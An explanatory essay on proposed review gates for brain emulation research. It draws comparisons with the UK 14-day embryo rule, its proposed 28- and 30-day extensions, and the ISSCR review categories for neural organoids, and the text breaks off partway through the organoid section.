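# Staged Review Checkpoints for Brain Emulation Research

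## What is brain emulation, and why propose review gates for it?

Brain emulation is the attempt to copy a nervous system into software closely enough that the copy works as the original does. Most neuroscientists who pursue it want to learn how neural circuits produce behaviour, and some hope to test treatments on a model before trying them on patients. A few people in the field also want to copy human minds eventually. Nobody has yet made a convincing copy of even a worm's nervous system. But a copy that works like a brain might be able to suffer, and no rule now sets the point at which such work needs outside approval. One proposed remedy is a series of review gates, which are points in a research programme that a team may not pass without notifying someone, undergoing review or getting permission. The gates would become stricter as the copies became more complete.

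### Recording, mapping and running

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model built from both.

Recording requires a living animal. Researchers either engineer neurons to glow when they are active and film them through a microscope, or push fine electrodes into the tissue. They use the recordings to tune the model and later to test it. No team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single cells. The best attempts reach roughly 80 per cent in larval zebrafish and half in the roundworm *C. elegans*, mostly at frame rates too slow to catch individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal. In the fruit fly, they reach about 1 per cent.

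Mapping requires a dead brain. A laboratory preserves the brain chemically, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographs each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, finished in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons still cost over $1,000 each because they are long and branching, and proofreading one can take a person 40 hours.

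To run the model, programmers turn the map into equations. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, each unit adds up its inputs, loses some charge over time and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed versions divide a neuron into compartments and track its ion channels. The program may also control a virtual body. If the body's movements change the model's sensory input, the setup is called a closed loop.

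Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to emulating small brains. A modern laptop can run an insect-scale model, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), a popular account by the report's project lead. By contrast, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai needed 14,012 graphics processors to run a human-scale model of 86 billion very simple neurons, and it still ran about 120 times slower than real time. Data is scarcer than computing power. A connectome gives the number of contacts between two neurons but not how strong they are, how long a signal takes to cross, or which chemicals are changing the behaviour of the whole circuit. Many different settings of those missing numbers can produce the same activity, so a model that matches a recording may still work differently from the brain.

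### What counts as an emulation

That last problem is why Zanichelli and colleagues separate emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone. The difference also matters for welfare, since a language model can produce the sentence "I am in pain" because people often write it, but an emulated animal that recoiled from a stimulus would do so for something like the same reasons as the original animal.

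Two other technologies are easy to confuse with emulation. A neural organoid is a small three-dimensional piece of living tissue, grown from human stem cells, that models part of the developing brain. It does not copy any particular individual's wiring. Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips whose circuits behave like networks of neurons. These chips could run an emulation, but they could also run a network that does not correspond to any animal.

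In practice, brain emulation is a matter of degree. Schons's working standard for a faithful emulation requires a verified map of every neuron, varied cell types, connections that grow and disappear, multi-compartment neurons, interacting chemical signals, millisecond timing and a virtual body. No existing model meets this standard.

### How far the work has come

The table shows the scale of the problem. The counts come from Zanichelli and colleagues and, for the honeybee and the human, from their companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025). The mouse and human maps are those that existed in autumn 2025.

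| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, in about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | whole brain and nerve cord, male and female |
| Honeybee | fewer than 1 million | none complete |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex, 104 neurons fully proofread |

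In the companion summary, the team argues that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons estimates three to eight years and about $100 million for an insect, with most of the money going to recording and mapping 50 individuals. His budget has question marks for the cost of modelling learning and chemical signalling, which may be the features that matter most to whether a copy can feel anything. His optimistic dates are the mid-2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human. His conservative dates are 10 to 20 years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for the human. These dates are extrapolated from 2025 trends, and AI that speeds up proofreading and modelling could bring them forward.

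### The flies of 2026

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that his team had "uploaded" a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg 2026), he credited the result to the wiring map, the number of synapses per connection, a list of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a leaky integrate-and-fire model. He also claimed 91 per cent "behavior accuracy".

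Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came two days later. It supports a much smaller claim and does not include the 91 per cent figure. The team had joined together parts that other laboratories had already published: a model of about 140,000 brain neurons, a model of the visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints. The brain and body did form a closed loop, exchanging signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar activated taste neurons, activity spread through the modelled brain, a few output neurons steered the body, and the movement changed what the fly sensed next. But a real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons carrying commands to its body, and Eon used only a handful. Controllers trained in advance to imitate real flies produced the walking, and the team set by hand how much turning a given amount of firing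 would cause. It described the visual signals as "decorative", since they barely affected behaviour, and acknowledged that learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with a control experiment that she discussed in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Her team connected a *worm's* connectome to the fly body. After training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success, the combination walked, so a walking virtual fly is poor evidence that the fly's wiring produces the walking. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, by an independent writer, points out that an earlier NeuroMechFly video, which used no connectome, looks remarkably like Eon's. The objection is weaker for feeding and grooming, because the brain model had already reproduced parts of those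 circuits without a body. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the model was not a full copy of a fly and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

Eon's connectome covered only the brain, so the team had to guess how the brain's commands reach the legs. Later maps also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Nature* published a map of the female brain and nerve cord on 8 June, according to an editor's note to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) followed in *Cell* on 3 September with the male equivalent. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in the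 male map, the most neurons in any complete map to date. The map, which anyone can download, took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

Within days, hobbyists had fly brain models playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, trading cryptocurrency and steering Super Mario into walls. One developer fed each frame of the shooting game Doom to the model's sensory neurons and read game controls off its activity. Whenever the player took damage, he stimulated two of the model's dopamine cells as reinforcement, as Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes. By late September there were hundreds of such projects. A year earlier, Zanichelli and colleagues had estimated that fewer than 500 people worked directly on brain emulation.

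In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could trace. He concluded that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement, that nobody had uploaded a fly, and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The Beat Saber player had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until the game went well, which made the fly's own wiring irrelevant. He wrote that getting an intact connectome to sense and act remains a research-grade problem.

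When he wrote this on 14 September, research groups were already working on it. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026), researchers simulated parts of the connectome alongside rewired versions, the kind of control Brunton's experiment called for. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) followed in October, using the female map and some code written by AI models. In *The cyborg fly* (2026), published in November, reflexes still worked after a switch to engineered actuators, but coordination still needed stand-ins. The wiring alone seems to produce some simple reactions but, so far, much less of the coordinated behaviour that a viewer would recognise as a fly's.

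### The welfare worry

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. If an emulation were sentient, it would be hard to deny it some moral status, and ordinary software development habits would start to look wrong.

Early brain emulations will be faulty. Schons describes current neuron models as less varied than real neurons and liable to become chaotic unless someone intervenes. In an animal, such runaway firing is a seizure. The models also lack some chemical systems, including ones that dampen pain in living brains.

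Emulations are also easy to copy and rerun. A programmer looking for a bug may start and stop the same fly model thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas a living fly dies only once. Hardware will make this easier still. In *FPGAFly* (2026), engineers fitted a 166,700-neuron fly connectome onto a single reprogrammable chip.

A copy may also have no means of showing distress. Eon's fly could turn, walk, groom and feed because its builders had connected those outputs. In the brain model, neurons that detect a looming threat activated escape neurons, but the team had not yet given the body any escape behaviour. The model could therefore respond to a threat with nothing visible on the screen. Calm behaviour in such a model is no evidence that it feels no fear, though activity in its escape neurons is no evidence that it does.

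How seriously to take this depends partly on what consciousness is, and the main theories disagree.

- Global workspace theory holds that a state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once.
- Recurrent processing theory locates consciousness in signals that loop back to the sensory areas they came from.
- Higher-order theories require the brain to represent its own states, so that it is in some sense aware of being in them.
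- Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the causal structure of the physical system itself, so software on an ordinary computer would have next to none, however lifelike its behaviour.
- Biological views tie feeling to a living body's regulation of itself, which a program does not do.

On the first three, a sufficiently faithful copy of a sentient animal would probably be sentient, while on the last two it probably would not, at least on present machines. No experiment has settled the matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and ethics out of their report. Andregg wrote that nobody knows what his fly's experience is, and that his company takes the possibility seriously. Mineault's flat denial is well supported for the September demonstrations, which had identical neurons and broken loops, but it is much less well supported for the models that groups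 are building now, and even less for a mouse. Anders Sandberg, who has long written about emulation, has proposed assuming, until there is evidence against it, that an emulated animal can suffer as the original could.

One objection to review gates for fly emulations is that laboratories breed and kill living flies by the million without asking anyone's permission, so it would be odd to protect a crude copy of one. The blogger Matt Webb, who confessed to moral unease about the demonstrations, grants the point. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026), he judges the connectome unlikely to be sentient and says that the games should go on. He worries instead about the habit being formed, since the same casualness might later extend to a copy of a cat or a human baby. The funding plans give this worry some force. Zanichelli and colleagues expect working emulations of small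 animals to justify the far larger investments that mammals need, and they think a mouse emulation would probably set off massive spending on human ones. Rules introduced only after a mouse emulation would therefore come after the large investments in mammals had been made.

### The five parts of a gate

To work as a rule, a gate needs a trigger, a reviewer, a set of possible decisions, a sanction and a procedure for revision.

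The trigger is the fact about a project that brings the gate into force, such as a number of neurons or the first closed-loop run. Anyone can check some triggers by counting or looking, but others require judgment, and even apparently simple ones can be of this kind. For instance, "whole brain" has no standard meaning in the field, so Zanichelli and colleagues had to adopt their own threshold of 90 per cent of the neurons.

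The reviewer is the person or body that examines the project once the trigger is met. Independent reviewers will be hard to find because the field is so small that the people best able to judge an emulation will often be its builders' colleagues or competitors. Shiu, for example, created the fly brain model that Eon used, co-authored the State of Brain Emulation report, and runs Eon's engineering.

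Reviewers should be able to do more than approve or reject a project. They might only record a notification, or approve the work with conditions, such as a cap on the number of runs, a log of the model's activity or a rule for when to stop. They might also postpone the project until missing evidence is available.

The sanction is the penalty for a team that goes through the gate without permission. It could be the loss of a grant, refusal by journals, withdrawal of a licence or, under a statute, prosecution. The first two would do little to deter a hobbyist working with a laptop and a public file.

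A revision procedure sets out who may change a gate's trigger, on what evidence and how often. Without one, the gate either goes out of date as the science advances or is set aside the first time it becomes inconvenient. This is a practical concern because emulation research moves quickly. A trigger based on Mineault's findings in mid-September would have needed review by November.

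## How does the 14-day limit on embryo research work, and why may it move?

The 14-day rule, the best-known research limit based on a count, bars laboratories from growing a human embryo for more than 14 days after fertilisation. It has been law in the United Kingdom since 1990, and most countries that permit embryo research have adopted it. It is a useful precedent for brain emulation because it let bitterly disputed research continue for decades, and because scientists can now grow embryos for about that long. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, recommended raising the limit to 30 days.

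### From an advisory board to a criminal offence

In 1979, a year after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born, an Ethics Advisory Board reported to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare on research that fertilises human eggs in the laboratory. The Board agreed that a human embryo deserved "profound respect", though not necessarily the full rights of a person, and noted that many embryos die in natural reproduction. It found the research acceptable on several conditions. The research had to aim mainly at making IVF safe and effective, and the donors of eggs and sperm had to consent. Researchers also had to stop growing an embryo at the stage when implantation in the womb is normally complete, which the Board put at 14 days. The Board used "acceptable" to mean only that the research was defensible, though still open to legitimate dispute. The limit never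 became US federal law.

Britain went further. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and embryo research. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) traces the key decision to a meeting on 9 November 1983, when the sixteen members chose the primitive streak, a landmark in the embryo's development, as the basis for a 14-day limit. Their 1984 report recommended making it a criminal offence to experiment on a live embryo after that point, according to the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*. Parliament made it an offence in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

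Under the Act, researchers must end an experiment when the primitive streak appears or at 14 days, whichever comes first, not counting time the embryo spends frozen. An experiment therefore ends on day 13 if the streak appears then, and at 14 days even if a slow embryo still has no streak. For this reason, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics remarked in 2017 that "primitive streak rule" would be a more precise name.

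The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the Act created, licenses each project. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) lists the terms. Applicants must show a specific purpose, a clear end point and auditable records, and anyone who grows an embryo past the limit faces up to ten years in prison. Embryos are also scarce and fairly easy to trace. Donors must consent to a named project, and only 12 clinics, about a tenth of the UK total, actively recruit them. In principle, an inspector can follow an embryo from the clinic to its disposal. Brain models can't be traced this way, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

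### What happens at day 14

During the first week the fertilised egg divides into a hollow ball of cells, and around day six or seven it starts to burrow into the lining of the womb. About a week later a groove called the primitive streak forms in the layer of cells that will become the body. It fixes the embryo's symmetry and marks the start of gastrulation, in which that single layer becomes the three layers that later form the organs.

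One argument for the moral importance of the primitive streak is that it settles how many individuals there are. Before it forms, an embryo can split into identical twins, so nobody can say whether it will become one person or two. Another argument is that an embryo without a nervous system cannot feel pain. The Warnock committee referred to both arguments, according to a companion briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics on the ethics of the rule. The committee wanted to give embryos some protection while letting some research go ahead, and did not think that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14.

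Neither argument supports day 14 exactly. On the standard account, twinning can happen as late as day 21 in very rare cases, while a rival account places it much earlier, according to MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation*, an opinion piece by an opponent of embryo research. The argument from sentience supports day 14 even less. The first rudiments of the brain and spinal cord appear in the third week, but an embryo almost certainly cannot feel anything with them, so concern about pain alone would allow a later limit.

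Many people care more about the embryo's potential to become a person. In *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson calls this potential the embryo's defining feature. But the philosopher Elselijn Kingma, whose argument the MercatorNet piece discusses, holds that an embryo too old to implant has lost it. If she is right, a laboratory embryo's claim to protection weakens in the second week, whereas it should strengthen then if moral status grows with biological complexity.

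### A number that everyone can count

Warnock acknowledged that the number was not precise. In a 2017 essay for the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British fertility and genetics charity, she explained that the committee could have tied the limit to a stage of development. But a scientist accused of breaking such a law might then have replied that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, and every case would have needed its own expert investigation. A limit in days avoids this because, she wrote, "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." The committee relied on a developmental biologist, Anne McLaren, to understand what happens in the embryo at that age, but an inspector needs only dated records to enforce the rule.

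She partly accepted the charge of arbitrariness. The committee had not picked the number at random, but it could have chosen a slightly different one. In an interview at the age of 94, excerpted by BioEdge, she said the proposals got through Parliament only because they set a definite number of days. That is one participant's judgment, made nearly thirty years later, but she was well placed to make it.

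The number was also meant to answer the slippery slope argument. Opponents predicted in 1990 that scientists would soon disregard any limit, as they thought doctors had done with late abortions. Warnock believed that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could stop such a slide. So in 2017 she wanted to keep the rule, at least for the time being, even though scientists had persuaded her that they would learn a surprising amount from two or three extra days. She said she was not proud of her timidity and put it down entirely to politics. She feared that reopening the law would endanger all the progress made since 1990.

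### A limit out of reach

For its first 26 years, the limit probably did not end any experiments. When the committee proposed it, laboratories could keep an embryo alive for five or six days. Warnock put the record before 2016 at nine days, and the usual survival time at three to five. The main obstacle was implantation. In the body, an embryo attaches to the womb and exchanges signals with it, and a dish of nutrients does not reproduce this well.

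In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University reported that they had grown human embryos to 12 or 13 days without maternal tissue. They then destroyed the embryos to stay within the 14-day limit. The embryos had not developed normally in every respect, but this was the first time the rule had ended an experiment that might otherwise have continued.

Nobody knows how much longer human embryos could be grown in the laboratory. The Nuffield Council's reviewers found no study that had grown one past day 14, even in places where the law might permit it. Researchers have grown monkey embryos to about 27 days, though not reliably, and human embryos implant and develop differently. Laboratories are now adding cells from the womb lining to their cultures, which should help embryos develop for longer.

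### The proposals to extend it

Researchers want more time because of a gap in what they can observe. They must destroy a cultured embryo after day 14, and tissue from miscarriages and terminations becomes available only from about day 28. In between, the three layers form and the organs begin to develop, and errors in these processes may cause miscarriages, heart defects and spina bifida. Most proposals stop at about 28 days because researchers then have another source of evidence.

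Official opinion on the limit has shifted within a decade. A 2017 Nuffield Council workshop found no strong grounds for expecting rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed the 14-day limit from its list of prohibitions (European Institute of Bioethics, *The International Society for Stem Cell Research Drops the 14-day Limit*). The society proposed case-by-case review of longer culture in countries where the law allows it and the public supports it.

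In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a fixed limit of 28 days. Its committee judged that this would satisfy "proportionality and subsidiarity" (quoted in PET's *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14-day limit*). These principles mean that the knowledge has to be worth the use of embryos, and that scientists must have no other, less contentious way to get it.

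In November 2024, the HFEA also chose 28 days. Thompson explained the reasoning in a speech soon afterwards. The board accepted that scientists had more to learn about development before day 14, but saw no need for them to finish that work before studying later embryos, because the later research would address different questions. Because embryo research was already lawful, the board also thought it ethical to learn as much as possible from each embryo.

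The procedure that the HFEA proposed is the more interesting part for brain emulation. It would replace the single limit with three stages. An ordinary licence would cover research up to day 14. Between days 14 and 28, each team would have to persuade a licence committee that it needed a particular number of days, and embryos would generally be grown for the shortest time that answered the question. Growing them past day 28 would be prohibited. This system would be more flexible than a single limit but harder to apply, because a committee would have to judge whether a team really needed 21 days rather than 18.

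In 2025, an international group of experts published a "roadmap" for extending the limit to 28 days, according to PET's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. Critics were unconvinced. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* suggests that the science has advanced less solidly than its practitioners presumably hoped, which raises the question of why the campaign is happening now.

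### The Nuffield Council's 30 days

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' review ran from early 2025 and relied heavily on public dialogue. The Council's *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) describes two stages. First, 135 people took part in community conversations, including people from groups that medical research usually neglects and people with relevant personal experience. Then a citizens' summit, which eventually had 110 members chosen to reflect the UK population, met for 25 hours over six sessions. Its members learned about embryo development and the alternatives to embryo research before deliberating.

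They also explored possible futures through short fictional scenes, nine of which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics has put online as part of its *Public dialogue*. In one, a woman and her aunt, a doctor, sit on a park bench and discuss new research into recurrent miscarriage. In another, a Christian father and daughter disagree about embryo research at the kitchen table.

In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics told parliamentarians that it aimed to map the options, not to advocate a particular outcome. In December it recommended extending the limit to 30 days. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Norah Fogarty of King's College London gave the main reasons for that figure, arguing that the public supports research into miscarriage, stillbirth and congenital conditions, and that 30 days would let scientists observe the stages at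 which these conditions arise. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute welcomed both the extension and the accompanying requirement for robust review.

Other evidence on public opinion favours an extension, but not overwhelmingly. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, 48 per cent supported an extension to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep the limit and 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research. The rest did not know. Participants in a 2023 dialogue were open to a modest extension, but they worried about slippery slopes and wanted clear boundaries.

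A 30-day limit would still fall before day 40, which is important in Jewish thought and is the earliest date at which many Islamic commentators believe the soul enters the embryo. In its ethics briefing, the Council warns against treating this as religious approval. Moving the limit from 14 to 30 days would change little for those who believe that life deserves full protection from conception.

The extension would, however, weaken the original argument that the embryo has no nervous system. By day 30 it has the beginnings of a brain and spinal cord, so supporters would have to argue instead that its nervous system is too immature for it to feel anything. This is very probably true, but it depends on a judgment about what immature nervous tissue can do, which an inspector cannot check by looking. Anyone setting a limit for emulated brains would face that judgment from the start.

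No law has changed as a result of these proposals. In the UK the limit is still 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, and the HFEA says that any new limit would need a change in the law. Hamm, the Nuffield Council's director, wrote in 2026 that many countries were exploring reform but none had yet acted. France is preparing to revise its bioethics law, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the revision might mean for embryo research.

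### Embryo models

Scientists can now grow embryo models, which imitate embryos but are made from stem cells, without fertilisation. These models are a growing part of the field, but a limit counted from fertilisation cannot cover them, however many days it allows, because an inspector would have no starting date.

Counting days from the start of culture would not solve the problem, because an embryo model can skip much of normal development. Human gastruloids, clusters of stem cells that imitate gastrulation, resemble parts of an embryo about 18 to 21 days old after only a few days in culture. They lack the supporting tissues that an embryo needs to implant, and most lack the region where the brain develops, but researchers have found ways to add a brain-like region.

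British law does not explicitly cover these models, and the main guidance is a voluntary code that PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research centre, published in 2024. In Australia, a legal interpretation brought the models under the rules for embryos, which effectively halted the research, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The Council wants Parliament to define models and embryos as distinct, ban implanting a model in a person or an animal for reproduction, and create a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting where officials can test rules before making them permanent. It had argued for such prohibitions in an earlier report (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2024). One of its concerns is that future models might become able to feel pain.

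The stem cell society has also changed its rules for embryo models. Its 2021 guidelines required specialised review for "integrated" models, which imitate a whole embryo with its supporting tissues, but researchers mostly had only to report "non-integrated" ones. Newer models blurred the distinction, and the society dropped it in a 2025 update. Every three-dimensional embryo model now needs a clear scientific rationale, a defined end point and an appropriate form of oversight. The update sets no general limit in days, but it forbids transferring a model to a human or animal womb or growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive as a living being.

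This makes the rule harder to evade on a technicality but also harder to enforce from outside, since someone has to decide whether each proposed end point is reasonable. The developmental biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues have since proposed an ethical framework for the field, which Starr (2026) discusses in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*. Counting days let regulators avoid the question in that title, and it worked as a substitute while every embryo developed along the same path at roughly the same speed. Emulations do not share such a path. Two models with the same number of neurons could differ in everything that might matter to whether they feel, so a limit based on neuron count could fail in the same way.

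### Was it ever a moral limit?

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, made a more basic criticism of the Nuffield Council's recommendation. The Science Media Centre published her response alongside those of scientists who welcomed the recommendation. She pointed out that when Britain adopted the rule, nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than a few days, so it hardly restricted anyone. As soon as longer culture looked feasible, scientists started calling for an extension. She suspects that the limit was only ever a "pragmatic symbol" of what the public would accept, not a moral constraint.

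Warnock anticipated this in 2017, when she wrote that opponents could now argue, though not prove, that the rule had survived only because no researcher had been able to break it. She in effect conceded much of Smajdor's point, since she defended 14 days as a workable and politically necessary limit, never as the moment when an embryo begins to matter.

But a pragmatic limit can still serve a moral purpose. The Warnock committee's compromise required scientists to accept licences, inspections and the judgment of people outside their profession from the first day of an embryo's life in the laboratory. The 2016 teams stopped their experiments to comply with the limit. A rule can matter even if it restricts little when adopted, which is often the only time people will agree to it.

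It is harder to show that the rule kept public trust. The claim is plausible, given how fierce the opposition was in 1990 and how long the settlement has lasted. But the rule has been under real strain only since 2016, and we can't know what would have happened in Britain without it. We might not learn more from the new limit for some time. Like the old one, it would start out forbidding something nobody can yet do, since 30 days is longer than scientists have grown any human embryo in the lab, and slightly longer than the monkey cultures have lasted.

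Smajdor also complained that participants in the citizens' summit heard about the benefits of longer culture from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from it. She recalled that scientists had once made promises of cures from embryonic stem cells that now look exaggerated. Her complaint has some merit, because Fogarty and Lovell-Badge, who both welcomed the recommendation, had also reviewed a draft of the Council's 2025 briefing on the science. Their involvement was reasonable, because few other people know the subject as well, but it is the kind of dependence on scientists that she describes.

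The Council did raise the uncertainty with participants, though. In its ethics briefing, it asked how likely the benefits were and whether researchers needed live embryos to get them. It also paired the park-bench scene with a question about how hope and uncertainty should influence the decision. How participants judged these doubts matters more than whether they heard them, and a report on 110 people can only partly show how they judged them.

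Brain emulation would probably be less able than embryo research to judge whether a limit should move, because it has so few independent experts. If a regulator set a gate today for emulating a whole mouse brain, nobody could reach it, and few people would object until a team got close. That team would then hold most of the evidence about whether to move the gate. Warnock thought that any change to the embryo limit would need an inquiry as elaborate as her own, with many non-scientists among its members, because Parliament would not act on the word of scientists alone.

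## How is research on neural organoids reviewed, and what would trigger stricter review?

A laboratory can keep millions of human brain cells alive in a dish for years without approval from any specialised committee. The main international guidelines exempt neural organoids because nothing suggests that they can feel. Most experts agree, but they expect organoids to become more complex. Since 2021, three expert groups have considered what should trigger stricter review, but none defined the threshold. Reviewers of brain emulation would face a similar problem, because they would also have to judge a neural system that cannot describe its own experience.

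### What organoids can do now

Researchers often produce the stem cells by reprogramming adult skin or blood cells. Given nutrients and growth factors, the stem cells arrange themselves into tissue that resembles part of a fetal brain. A typical organoid is the size of a lentil and contains several million cells, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, its report on a November 2025 conference at Asilomar, California, states that some contain one to two million neurons.

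Organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from outside, and the cells in the middle die once an organoid is a few millimetres across. The largest were 4 millimetres wide in 2021, according to the National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021), and the limit is still a few millimetres.

An international team kept neural organoids alive for five years to study how they age (Tangermann, 2026, *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*). Most organoids resemble a fetal brain a few months after conception, but some of the oldest have developed a few features of a newborn's brain.

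To get past the size limit, laboratories join two or more organoids into an assembloid, in which the organoids form working connections. In one assembloid, which combines cortical and muscle tissue, stimulating the cortical part makes the muscle twitch. Another links four organoids to imitate the route by which touch and pain signals travel from the body to the cortex. Researchers have also used assembloids to study Timothy syndrome, a rare and serious genetic disorder. They watched young neurons migrate abnormally, then found a drug that corrected the problem in the dish. The drug is now in animal safety tests ahead of clinical trials.

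The other way past the limit is to put the organoid into an animal, whose blood vessels then grow into it. Researchers did this with adult mice in 2018 and newborn rats in 2022, and at least one team has used non-human primates. In the rats, activity in the human tissue could influence behaviour. The most striking case so far came in September 2026. Kaganovsky and colleagues engineered mice so that much of the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, would not develop, then transplanted human organoids into the empty space (Lavazza, 2026, *When sentience becomes a moving target*). The tissue grew extensively and connected with the animals' nervous systems (Montojo, 2026, *From Principles to Practice*).

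Neural organoids are far simpler than brains, and laboratories struggle to make them consistent in size and structure. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026) notes that the US government has promoted them as an alternative to research animals while scientists are still working on these limitations. More laboratories are therefore likely to use them.

### Why most experts think they are not sentient

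Participants at Asilomar thought current organoids were unlikely to be conscious. Organoids lack connections between the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neuroscientists think these connections are essential to consciousness in mammals. Unless someone transplants them, organoids also have no sense organs, muscles or body to regulate. One participant added that nervous systems evolved to carry internal representations that help an animal behave adaptively, and that this requires far more than any organoid has.

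These are good reasons, but they describe what organoids lack now, and laboratories are trying to supply much of it. The four-part assembloid already joins thalamic tissue to cortical tissue, although its single chain of signals is much simpler than the two-way signals in a mammal's brain. A transplanted organoid gains a blood supply and, through its host, a body and senses.

The participants also compared organoids with bees. Some organoids contain more neurons than a honeybee's brain, and scientists increasingly regard bees as potentially sentient. This rules out the argument that organoids are too small to feel, but it does little to show that they do feel. A bee's neurons form a complete brain in a body that flies, forages and learns, and an organoid has almost nothing in common with a bee except its number of neurons.

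Unlike an organoid, a faithful emulation of a bee would have the bee's organisation and a simulated body, but no living cells. Someone who dismisses organoids because they lack the right circuits should therefore worry more about a good emulation than about an organoid, while someone who thinks feeling depends on living tissue should worry less. Rules written for organoids can't simply be applied to emulations, because the two technologies lack different things.

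### The ISSCR's review categories

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) sorts research by how much review it needs. Its guidelines are not law, but many funders and journals expect researchers to follow them. The table summarises the categories in the ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025).

| Category | What the research team must do | Example |
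|---|---|---|
| 1A | Nothing beyond the usual laboratory oversight | Growing organoids in a dish |
| 1B | Report the work to a specialised committee, which normally takes no further action | Adding human stem cells to an animal embryo that will stay in a dish |
| 2 | Get a specialised committee's approval, and accept continuing review | Growing a human embryo for up to 14 days |
| 3A | Not proceed for now, because the work is unsafe or raises unresolved ethical issues | Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo |
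| 3B | Never proceed, because the work lacks a compelling rationale or most people consider it unethical | Placing an embryo model in a womb |

Organoids in a dish belong in Category 1A of the ISSCR guidelines. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute describes them as work that researchers must report, which would put them in 1B, but the guidelines list organoids in culture under 1A, and no later category mentions neural ones. According to a separate note, there is no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in them that would warrant specialised review. A team growing a two-million-neuron organoid therefore does not have to report it to a specialised committee, though the ISSCR encourages researchers to ask for advice about whether their work is exempt.

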